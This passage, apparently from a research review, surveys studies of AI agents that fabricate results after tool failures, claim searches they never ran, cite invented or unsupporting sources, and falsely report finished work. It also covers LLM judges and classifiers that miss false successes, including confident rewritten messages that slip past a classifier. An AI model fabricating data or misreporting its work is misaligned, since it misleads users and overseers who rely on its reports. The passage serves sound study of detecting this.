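| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
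| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% figure for partial data is probably too low because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example when the table already had only one row.

The rate of honest failure after a permission error was high partly because the harness stopped agents from changing the file's permissions, which left them with little to do except report the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these runs rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

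The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 after adding up half the rows of a table was in one of the partial-data runs. It added real rows correctly but assumed that it had all of them.

Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. They found that when an agent retried a visibly failing call three or more times, it fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% when it retried once or not at all. These results do not support another explanation they considered, that an agent retries a failing call until it runs short of steps and then makes something up.

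This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not control how often the agents retried. A tool that returns partial data never fails visibly, so those runs fell into the group with few retries and raised its fabrication rate. Among runs with a permission or login error, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

A separate test by Kaynar and colleagues gives better evidence because it varied only the content the tool returned and kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same.

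| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| An explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Only the content changed, so it must have caused the difference. The empty result carried no error, yet it led to only slightly more fabrication than the denial did. Sethi and colleagues' figures for empty and redacted results also suggest that an agent is most likely to go wrong when the failed tool gives it something to use.

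The share of honest failures barely changed across the three conditions, but the share of correct answers was 18.5 points higher with denial than with partial data. Agents seem to have found another source when it was clear that the first had failed.

### Reasoning and warnings

Kaynar and colleagues next repeated the experiment without written reasoning, so the agents issued their tool calls and answers directly. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the agents fabricated in some runs where they would otherwise have admitted failure. The researchers think writing out a thought such as "this result looks incomplete" gives the agent a chance to catch the problem before it builds on the data.

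Kraishan's experiment, from October 2026, seems to point in the opposite direction. Reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models. The experiment compared three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with one reasoning model and one ordinary model in each pair. The harness injected at most one fault into a multi-step task, and a judge model read what the agent said next to decide whether it had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value and 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. The last figure is partly explained by the test systems, which also produce some real errors.

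The two findings may be compatible. Kaynar and colleagues counted fabricated answers, while Kraishan's measure depended on what the agent said immediately after the fault. A reasoning model that noticed the fault and made a different call without comment could therefore appear to have missed it. Kraishan also found that reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, although they did not complete more tasks. Neither study is enough to conclude that a model sold as a reasoning model will fabricate less.

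Warnings in the prompt have had equally mixed results. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling the agent to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. The clause cut fabrication from 15% to 6% after permission errors and from 13% to 7% when a login was required. It made no real difference on partial data (38% without the clause and 40% with it). An agent that treats partial data as complete has no reason to apply the clause. Kraishan's prompt asked agents to check each tool result, but they detected faults no more often than without that instruction.

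In other experiments, warnings helped a great deal. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the calculator could be wrong, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 81%. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools. In one type of failure, a tool returned faulty data once, such as data that contradicted itself or was physically impossible, then correct data on the next call, so an agent only had to notice the problem and call the tool again. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 6.75% of these tasks, compared with 71.25% when the tools worked. A prompt that warned of tool failures and told the model to consider whether the data made sense raised this to 43.25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 5.75% to 27.75%.

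The warnings seem to work when the agent has a way to spot the error. A model can redo a sum, and it can recognize that a shop can't have a negative number of items in stock. But if a tool returns only half a table of plausible sales figures, the agent has no clue that rows are missing unless it already knows how many to expect.

Zhu and colleagues measured whether agents recovered, not whether they were honest, so a failed run may still have ended in a truthful report. But their results suggest that larger models have the weakness too. Even with the warning, the nine models' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower for faulty data than for explicit errors.

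### Why explicit errors still led to fabrication

Sethi and colleagues and Kaynar and colleagues both found that agents mostly handle or report a failure that comes with an explicit error, but often miss one they have to infer. Their results differ on how reliably an explicit error prevents fabrication. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers in 172 explicit-error trials under the deployment-style prompt. Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated in 16.0% of runs where the tool returned an explicit denial.

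The choice of models is part of the explanation. After a denial, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs. The kind of failure made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data.

The tasks also differed. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the agent had one tool and one question, so once the tool failed it could only report the failure or make something up. Kaynar and colleagues' agents went on to look for another source after the error, and could make mistakes at that stage. The researchers counted any wrong value as fabricated, which would include an arithmetic error on good data from the second source. They also did 360 runs without faults but do not report how many ended in a wrong answer, so readers cannot subtract ordinary mistakes from the 16.0%.

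The grading has other weak points. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a model from its own family, and one person checked a sample of 30 labels. Kaynar and colleagues compared only Claude models as judges, and one of their agents was also a Claude model. This matters less in their case, because the judge had the correct answer for comparison, and two of the judges agreed on 94% of a sample of runs.

### Missed errors and invented answers

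If the agent in the revenue case made an undetected error and did not fabricate anything, Kaynar and colleagues' overall fabrication rate of 17.3% is too high. Runs with partial data account for about a third of the fabrications they counted, and leaving those runs out lowers the rate to roughly 13.5%.

One way to decide such cases is to check what the agent could see when it answered. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *SSCBench* for newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They argue that an experimenter can say an agent relied on a false value despite contrary evidence only if the agent had received that evidence before using the value. Because the agent chooses its own tool calls, it may receive the evidence in one run but not in another, even when the fault is the same.

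In one test, an airline tool confirmed a reservation change that the harness had secretly blocked. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those runs, saw it only afterward in 27, and never looked in 57. One version of GPT-5.6, called Luna, reread the reservation before making any claim in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it and was misled in all 30 of its runs.

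An agent can hardly be said to have fabricated a result that its tool explicitly confirmed. The agent could have checked the result, but many people would also trust a confirmation message from an airline.

In another test, He and colleagues changed the return date in a booking so that it fell before the outbound flight, and left the outbound date in the same record. The agents accepted the false date in all 149 runs. Again they had invented nothing, but this failure is harder to excuse because they overlooked a contradiction within a single record.

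The revenue case falls between these two. As in all of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, the agent had another way to get the correct total, so it could have discovered the shortfall, but nothing in the published example suggests that the rows looked incomplete. The $32,000 figure is therefore best described as an undetected error, although the agent had no basis for writing "across all rows".

### Live services and how often tools fail silently

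Experiments with stub tools do not show whether real services fail in these ways. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on live commercial services. In a typical task, the model had to find how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. The service's department filter did not recognise the word "engineering", but the service returned a success status and zero results instead of an error.

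In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty response like this, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without qualification. In 12%, the agent gave a figure that the tool had not returned, such as "5–7 million". In another 12%, it tried a different search term, which never worked. The agents made no false claims of absence when the service returned real data, which suggests that the empty response caused those claims.

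Most of the answers included hedges, which Sethi and colleagues almost never saw. This may be because a zero raises more doubt than other values do. The hedges were of limited use because the user knew even less than the agent about what had gone wrong.

Li and colleagues eliminated the failure by changing the tool's description. The original description gave one example of an accepted department, and the models picked an unrecognised term in all 88 attempts. When the description listed every accepted term in a form that software could check, they did so in none of 89. The list guides the model's choice, and the software can reject any wrong term with an explicit error. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services, although their results mostly reflect badly on its suppliers.

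All the rates in these experiments come from runs in which the researchers made a tool fail. How often users meet such failures depends on how often tools fail silently in practice, and there is little data on this. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that checks tool results for signs of silent failure. The program flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. This is a rough estimate of the silent failure rate, because some flags may be false alarms and the program missed more than half of a set of test faults copied from real incidents.

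Small failure rates add up over long tasks. If 0.80% of calls failed silently and independently, an agent that made 50 calls per task would encounter at least one silent failure in about a third of its tasks. But the flags were concentrated in 54 of the 427 tools, so an agent that relies on one of those could encounter silent failures regularly, while most other agents would rarely encounter one.

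## Invented searches and sources in research agents

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations. It usually has a search tool, which returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets (the few lines of text shown under each result), and a fetch tool, which opens one address and returns the text of the page. In many systems, the model writes the citations along with the rest of the report, so they may not match what the tools returned. Readers still tend to take them as a list of what the agent read.

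An agent writing a report on heat pump sales in Germany might say that it searched an industry database when the record of its run contains no such search. It might cite a page it saw in search results but never opened, or a web address that has never existed. It might also cite a real page for a sales figure that the page does not contain. Researchers have mostly measured invented addresses and unsupported claims, because anyone with the finished report can check for them. Finding an invented search or an unopened page requires the record of the run.

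### Searches that never ran

An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, describes a small test of five models. The tester asked for current facts, such as the weather in Tokyo, with and without tools. A program then scanned the answers for phrases like "I searched" and compared them with the actual tool calls. Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout each falsely claimed to have used a tool in 16.7% of trials, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 7.1%. Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2 never did.

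In one trial, the tester asked Qwen3 for Apple's share price without giving it any tools. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had a stock price tool and had confirmed the tool was available, then answered $193.67. A Llama 4 model given the same question replied that it could not look up current prices.

The test shows that some models behave this way, but it is too small to rank them. With 6 to 14 trials per condition, 7.1% is probably one answer in 14, and 16.7% is one in six or two in 12. A model that made no false claims in 14 trials could still make them nearly a fifth of the time. The post's summary lists Qwen3 as failing and the Llama models as passing, although Llama 4 Scout had the same rate as Qwen3. Another reason for caution is that moderators apparently rejected the post, since LessWrong displays its rule against posts written by language models at the top of the page.

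Agents that write long reports can also falsely claim to have done other research. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), from the phone maker OPPO, describes an agent that had to review original studies of AI-assisted psychotherapy. The agent wrote that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements". Several of its 24 references had broken links or pointed to non-existent entries in an archive of medical papers, and at least one was a review or commentary, which the user had asked it to leave out. In another case, Perplexity Deep Research recognised that it could not reach the databases it needed for a statistical survey of the literature on corrosion, but it still filled in every section of the planned report.

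### Pages known only from a snippet

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts runs in which an agent relied on search snippets when it should have opened the pages. The agents had only a search tool and a fetch tool, and GPT-5 read the traces and labelled the errors. On 100 hard questions from the benchmark BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini relied on snippets in 20 runs and the open-weight model MiroThinker-30B in 17. On three other sets of questions, the counts ranged from 0 to 14.

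These figures do not measure the share of citations to unopened pages. The agents were looking for short answers, and some of the runs counted may have ended without a citation to the page in question. A snippet can also be accurate. If it gives the sales figure correctly, the agent has real evidence for it but has not seen the surrounding text, which might say the figure is a forecast.

### Addresses that do not exist

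Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 23,269 web addresses that ten models had cited in answers to 100 research questions. They requested each address and looked up those that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a failed address as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

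By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI Deep Research 3.5%. The Gemini agent cited about 113 addresses per report, so a typical report contained around 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent cited about 41, of which one or two were invented. The other eight models, which ran a simpler search before answering, invented between 3.0% and 8.8% of theirs.

Rao and colleagues found a combined rate of 10.7% for the two deep research agents, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. But the Gemini agent supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses in the combined figure, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The gap may therefore reflect the Gemini agent more than deep research in general.

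They describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that refused access to their program. However, other errors inflate the rates, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. They also counted connection errors as failures, but when they retried a sample of such addresses from a second set of questions in a real browser, about half led to working sites.

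An agent can avoid most broken addresses if it tests them before it answers. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that requests an address and checks the archive, and asked them 435 questions. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated access. The method also needs a capable model. In a preliminary test, GPT-5-nano called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work.

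### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link does not show that the page supports the claim. *MagTrace* (2026) describes a system that looks up the magnetic properties of materials in scientific papers. When the model answered from memory, 17% of the abstracts it cited contradicted its claim. When it used search, 5% to 7% did. All of these papers exist, so checking that they exist would not have revealed the contradictions.

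Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the problem in reports by 14 models with web search. Their program paired each sentence with the address it cited and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Some of the results were:

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported by the page |
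|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links will therefore usually find relevant pages, even in a report where half of the cited claims lack support.

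Not all of the unsupported claims are inventions. The judge also failed claims it was uncertain about. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the agent may not have meant to attribute to that page. The judge of topic saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the judge of facts saw the same shortened text, it would have missed any support further down. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues drew on 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model.

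More searching made the citations worse. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. The share fell to 46% with a limit of 10 calls and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell more slowly, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Agents that search more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

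Other citation audits have found similarly wide ranges. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The OPPO team used a language model to compare cited statements with the pages they cited, and found support for 66% of statements from OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 57% from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and 5% from Perplexity Deep Research.

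The OPPO team also used five language models and human experts to sort the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The most common type, at 18.95% of the failures, was inventing professional-looking data, methods or references. For example, Kimi K2 gave a private investor's audited annual return as 30.2%, although such figures are generally not public.

### Audits of whole runs

If a cited page does not support a claim, the agent may have found the fact on another page and cited the wrong one, or it may have had no source. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated these cases for six agents on 100 questions. They split each run into single claims and compared each cited claim in the final report with the pages it cited. If those pages did not support the claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved, and called the claim misattributed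 if they found support there and fabricated if they did not. They compared claims from earlier in the run directly with all the retrieved pages.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

Two thirds of the faulty claims by Salesforce's agent had support on another page, compared with about one third of those by OpenAI's. Better tracking of sources could have corrected most of the Salesforce agent's errors, but most of the OpenAI agent's faulty claims would have needed new evidence or deletion.

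These rates are probably higher than users would see in ordinary work, because Zhan and colleagues chose questions that cause errors. They took 75 on which two other agents had done badly and wrote 25 that have no answer. Gemini answered all 25. The checker also makes mistakes. It was right 95.2% of the time on one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% on another, and the second test's error rate of about 13% is as large as most of the rates in the table. Zhan and colleagues also had to reconstruct the commercial agents' runs from what their websites displayed, so a claim based on a page that the website did not show would look fabricated.

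Yu and colleagues counted whole reports instead of claims. GPT-5 judged that 25 of 100 reports from Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, and 80 of 100 from Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, contained material that the retrieved sources did not support. A long report counts as faulty even if only one claim is unsupported, so these figures are compatible with the much lower rates per claim. The two systems differed in both model and software, and GPT-5 was judging its own reports in the case of Open Deep Research.

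### Checking citations against the log

With the report and the trace, a person or program can look for all four faults.

| Step | Fault it catches | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| List each cited address and the sentences that cite it | None, but the later steps need the list | Sentences paired with the wrong citation |
| Compare the report with the log of searches and fetched pages | Searches that never ran and pages never opened | Redirected addresses, facts taken from snippets, incomplete logs |
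| Fetch each cited page again | Addresses that do not exist | Dead pages, paywalls, blocks on automated access |
| Compare each claim with the page text | Claims that the page does not support | Changed pages, missing text, mistakes by the judge |

The comparison with the log can be strict or lenient. *Wayfinder* (2026), a system that learns which sources to search, accepts a cited document if its identifier appears in any tool output. On the open web, that rule would reject most invented addresses but accept a page that the agent saw only in a list of results. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) is stricter for tasks that require citations, and checks that each source appears in the agent's browsing history. A checker that keeps the snippets from search results can distinguish an agent that relied on a snippet from one that had no evidence.

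The log has to be complete and come from the harness. Some systems have several agents do the reading and another write the report, so the checker needs records from all of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore gives its human checkers a list of every address that the subordinate agents verified. A harness that signs its records, as in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, can also expose an invented source, because the source will have no receipt. But even a genuine fetch may have returned a success status with only a login page or a CAPTCHA, so the agent opened the address but never saw the article.

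Fetching the page again produces many false alarms if the checker treats every failure as an invention. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an official source that was unreachable because the government had shut down the site. Academic publishers also often block automated requests. When Rao and colleagues retried 383 addresses that had refused access, 99.7% belonged to working sites. *LongSearchEval* (2026) therefore records timeouts and blocks separately from fabricated addresses. If the log shows that an address returned the article during the run, the agent did not invent it, even if the address fails a week later.

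For the last step, the best protection against changed pages is to save the text when the agent fetches it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of AI search engines, stored a checksum for each cited page. A checksum is a short code computed from the page's text, and comparing it with a later one reveals whether the text has changed. The developers of *MIRA* (2026), a research agent that writes illustrated reports, reopened the pages cited in their sample reports. When a journal blocked automated access, the developers checked the claims against text captured during the run.

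The saved text shows whether the agent had evidence for its claim, and the current page shows whether a reader can confirm it. If the current page supports the sales figure but the saved text does not, the figure is correct but the agent did not get it from that page.

The comparison has to cover names and dates as well as the main point. In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), OpenAI Deep Research correctly described a training method and cited a real paper that contains it, so a judge that looked only for the method would have passed the citation. But Deep Research credited the work to "Kulkarni", who did not write that paper but had written a different one on the same subject.

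## Claims of finished work checked against the final state

A state check tests for false claims of success by comparing what an agent says it did, such as changing a flight booking, with what the system contains afterwards. Benchmarks usually apply a stricter test and compare the whole final state with the one that a correct solution would have produced. This requires an answer key, which a company handling ordinary customer requests does not have. An agent can also fail the stricter test when its claim is true. For example, if it cancels a booking against the airline's rules and tells the customer it has done so, the benchmark scores the run as a failure.

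### Success claimed in failed runs

In June 2026, Advani used the stricter test to look for false successes in published runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, produced the 9,876 runs and failed 1,730 of them. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's closing message claimed success, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted it could not do the task or passed the customer to a human.

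| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 10.5% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6.2% |

Advani emphasises that false successes made up 45 to 48% of failed runs in airline and retail tasks. Most runs succeeded, so false successes were about a tenth of all runs in those two domains and 6% overall.

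False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These percentages don't measure how often each model misleads customers, because that also depends on how often it fails. A model that failed one run in ten and claimed success in 79% of those failures would give a false report in about 8% of its runs.

Telecom differs from the other domains because the customer can also act on the system and see, for example, whether the phone now works. Advani suggests that this discourages false claims. The explanation is plausible but rests on one domain with 15 cases. Telecom agents may also hand customers to a human more often for other reasons, and Advani counts every handover as honest.

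Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated email, shopping and payment apps. An AppWorld agent ends its work by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Among runs that failed the benchmark's tests and had one of these statuses recorded, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%.

For that figure, Advani left out two of the four agent designs, because they never wrote "fail", and any runs that stopped without writing a status. The two remaining designs account for 3,510 runs, of which 1,425, or 41%, were false successes. These agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about seven in ten of those reports were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the rate is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

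False success was most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where it made up 88.2% of failures, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. Many of the false claims may therefore come from agents that stopped too early.

### What the tau2-bench labels count

For tau2-bench, a program assigned the labels by searching each closing message for phrases from two lists. The success list includes "successfully", "all set" and "has been", and the honest failure list includes "I cannot" and "unable to process". A message with phrases from only one list got that list's label. The program marked the other 361 failures as ambiguous because their messages had phrases from both lists or neither. If all of them were false successes, false successes would rise from 6% to 10% of all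 runs.

Human reviewers confirmed 92 of 100 sampled false-success labels, so the crude method seems to identify confident closing messages fairly well. But the program never checked whether the action described in the message had happened. It relied on the benchmark's score for the whole run, and a run can fail because the agent took a real but forbidden action or got only three of four things right. Some of the 616 false successes may therefore be accurate accounts of what the agent did, even though the customer's problem remained unsolved.

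### Newer agents

Checking the final state cannot detect every kind of skipped work. If a user asks for a review of 40 files and the agent reads only 25, the files look the same as if it had read them all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each agent's report with the record of what it had read. The study gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran the commercial models in their makers' command-line software. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had appeared in a tool result.

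Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The table gives shares of all runs for some of the models.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
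| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Across all 12 models, 36% of runs ended in an explicit false claim. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

These rates are far above Advani's 6%, but that doesn't show that newer models are less honest. Files are easy to skip in a long review, and the prompts asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, so nearly every run contained a statement to check. Even so, the gap makes it hard to argue that false claims of finished work disappeared with the 2026 models.

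Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that agents on tau2-bench's telecom tasks instead tended to understate their progress once a task was finished. They told agents to end every message to the customer with a tag stating how far the task had got. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the system and reading its state. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct tag at all 726 checkpoints where work was under way, so it never declared a task finished too early. Once a task was finished, its tag was correct only 48.1% of the time, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same kind of error at completion.

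For GPT-6 Astra, these figures depend on ignoring extra formatting around its tags, which the strict scoring program rejected every time. The figures also come from the domain where Advani found almost no false successes, so the same models might falsely claim success more often when handling airline refunds.

### False statements in successful runs

A run can end in the correct state even though the agent told the customer something false. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each did the airline and retail tasks four times. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts on six points, including whether the agent had reported the tools' data accurately and had carried out the actions it claimed. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successful runs failed on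 at least one point and so counted as corrupt successes.

Most of the violations had nothing to do with fabricated tool results. Agents misstated the company's rules, or broke them. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand and published the share of each type of violation, from which one can work out approximate counts:

| Model | Successful airline runs | Misreported or invented data | Claimed actions not carried out | All violations |
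|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 120 | 2 | 7 | 37 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | about 96 | 8 | 1 | 46 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | about 80 | 27 | 14 | 95 |

False data and unexecuted actions affected at most about 8% of GPT-5's successful runs, 9% of Kimi's and half of Mistral's, even if each error occurred in a separate run. Mistral's errors included made-up flight details, but also wrong sums in refund calculations, which are closer to ordinary mistakes.

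GPT-5's most relevant fault was promising an action after the customer had agreed to it, then never making the tool call. Such a run can still pass if the correct outcome was to change nothing. The benchmark caused a few of the accidental successes, because the simulated customer sometimes approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change.

The manual check confirmed 94 to 95% of the runs that the GPT-5 judge had flagged, so the judge raised few false alarms. The check did not cover runs that the judge had passed, so it does not measure how many violations the judge missed.

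### Why LLM judges missed false success

A company without an answer key might ask another language model to read each run and decide whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested this approach and scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that tends to rate genuine successes as more suspicious than false ones scores below 0.5.

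The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani tried five ways of presenting the runs, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn. The best score on tau2-bench was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Sonnet did no better (0.632) when it saw the full conversation and the benchmark's list of expected actions.

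Advani's explanation is that the judges trust confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for likelihood of being finished when the agent used completion phrases than when it admitted defeat. Some of this difference is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Removing the closing message is a better test, and it raised the scores of four of the five judges by no more than 0.08. The scores remained low, so misplaced trust in the last message can explain only part of the problem.

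The judges' best score on AppWorld was 0.54, but this does not show that they missed false successes. Advani tested them on 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The agent had failed in all 200 runs, so a judge that correctly answered "no" each time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained small text classifiers to tell false successes from genuine ones. The simplest counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learns which of them tend to appear in false successes. It scored 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.83, as did a more complex classifier that used the same word counts as the simplest one.

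Advani defined false success partly by phrases in the closing message and then trained classifiers on text containing those phrases, so a classifier could score well just by relearning the definition. Two tests suggest that this is not the main reason for the high scores. When Advani hid the 30 most important phrases, one classifier's score fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.924.

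However, the 0.940 comes from a random split of the data, in which runs of the same task appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier can do well on such a split by recognising tasks that agents often fail. The fall to 0.83 on new tasks suggests that this happened to some extent.

The AppWorld experiment was meant to settle the matter, but it did not test whether a classifier can tell a true "success" from a false one, which is what an operator needs to know. The data again contained only failed runs, in which the agent reported either "success" or "fail". The classifier saw only the names of the agent's calls and scored 0.95 on new tasks, but it had learned to predict which of the two a failed agent would report. The labels came from a database field, so anyone can look up that report without a classifier.

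The tau2-bench classifier is more useful in practice. Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs, about 70 of them false successes, and enough staff to review 100. When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, so the staff would find about 50 of the 70 by reviewing the flagged runs. The other half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. A random sample of 100 runs would contain about seven false successes.

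Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate. The comparison is uneven because the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's sample but 7% of the classifier's. If the judge had the same hit and false-alarm rates in the classifier's sample, it would find roughly 16%, and about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. The classifier would still be far ahead, and the judge would lose its apparent advantage in precision (58% against 50%).

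Real use would be harder for the classifier than this test, because an operator would also have to deal with the 1,114 honest and ambiguous failures that Advani removed from the pool. Performance also drops in a new domain. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.69 on average. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83.

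The classifier might not notice an agent that had learned to sound convincing. In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, and the classifier flagged only 10 of the resulting false successes.

### Judges that can inspect the state

Advani's judges read a transcript but could not open the database, and all except Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly old models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such access helps in *AJ-Bench*. They collected 516 recorded results from agents that had searched the web, edited documents or worked with files and databases. For the documents, files and databases, they restored the system to the state the agent had left it in. Two models then judged the work, both with and without tools to investigate it.

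The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

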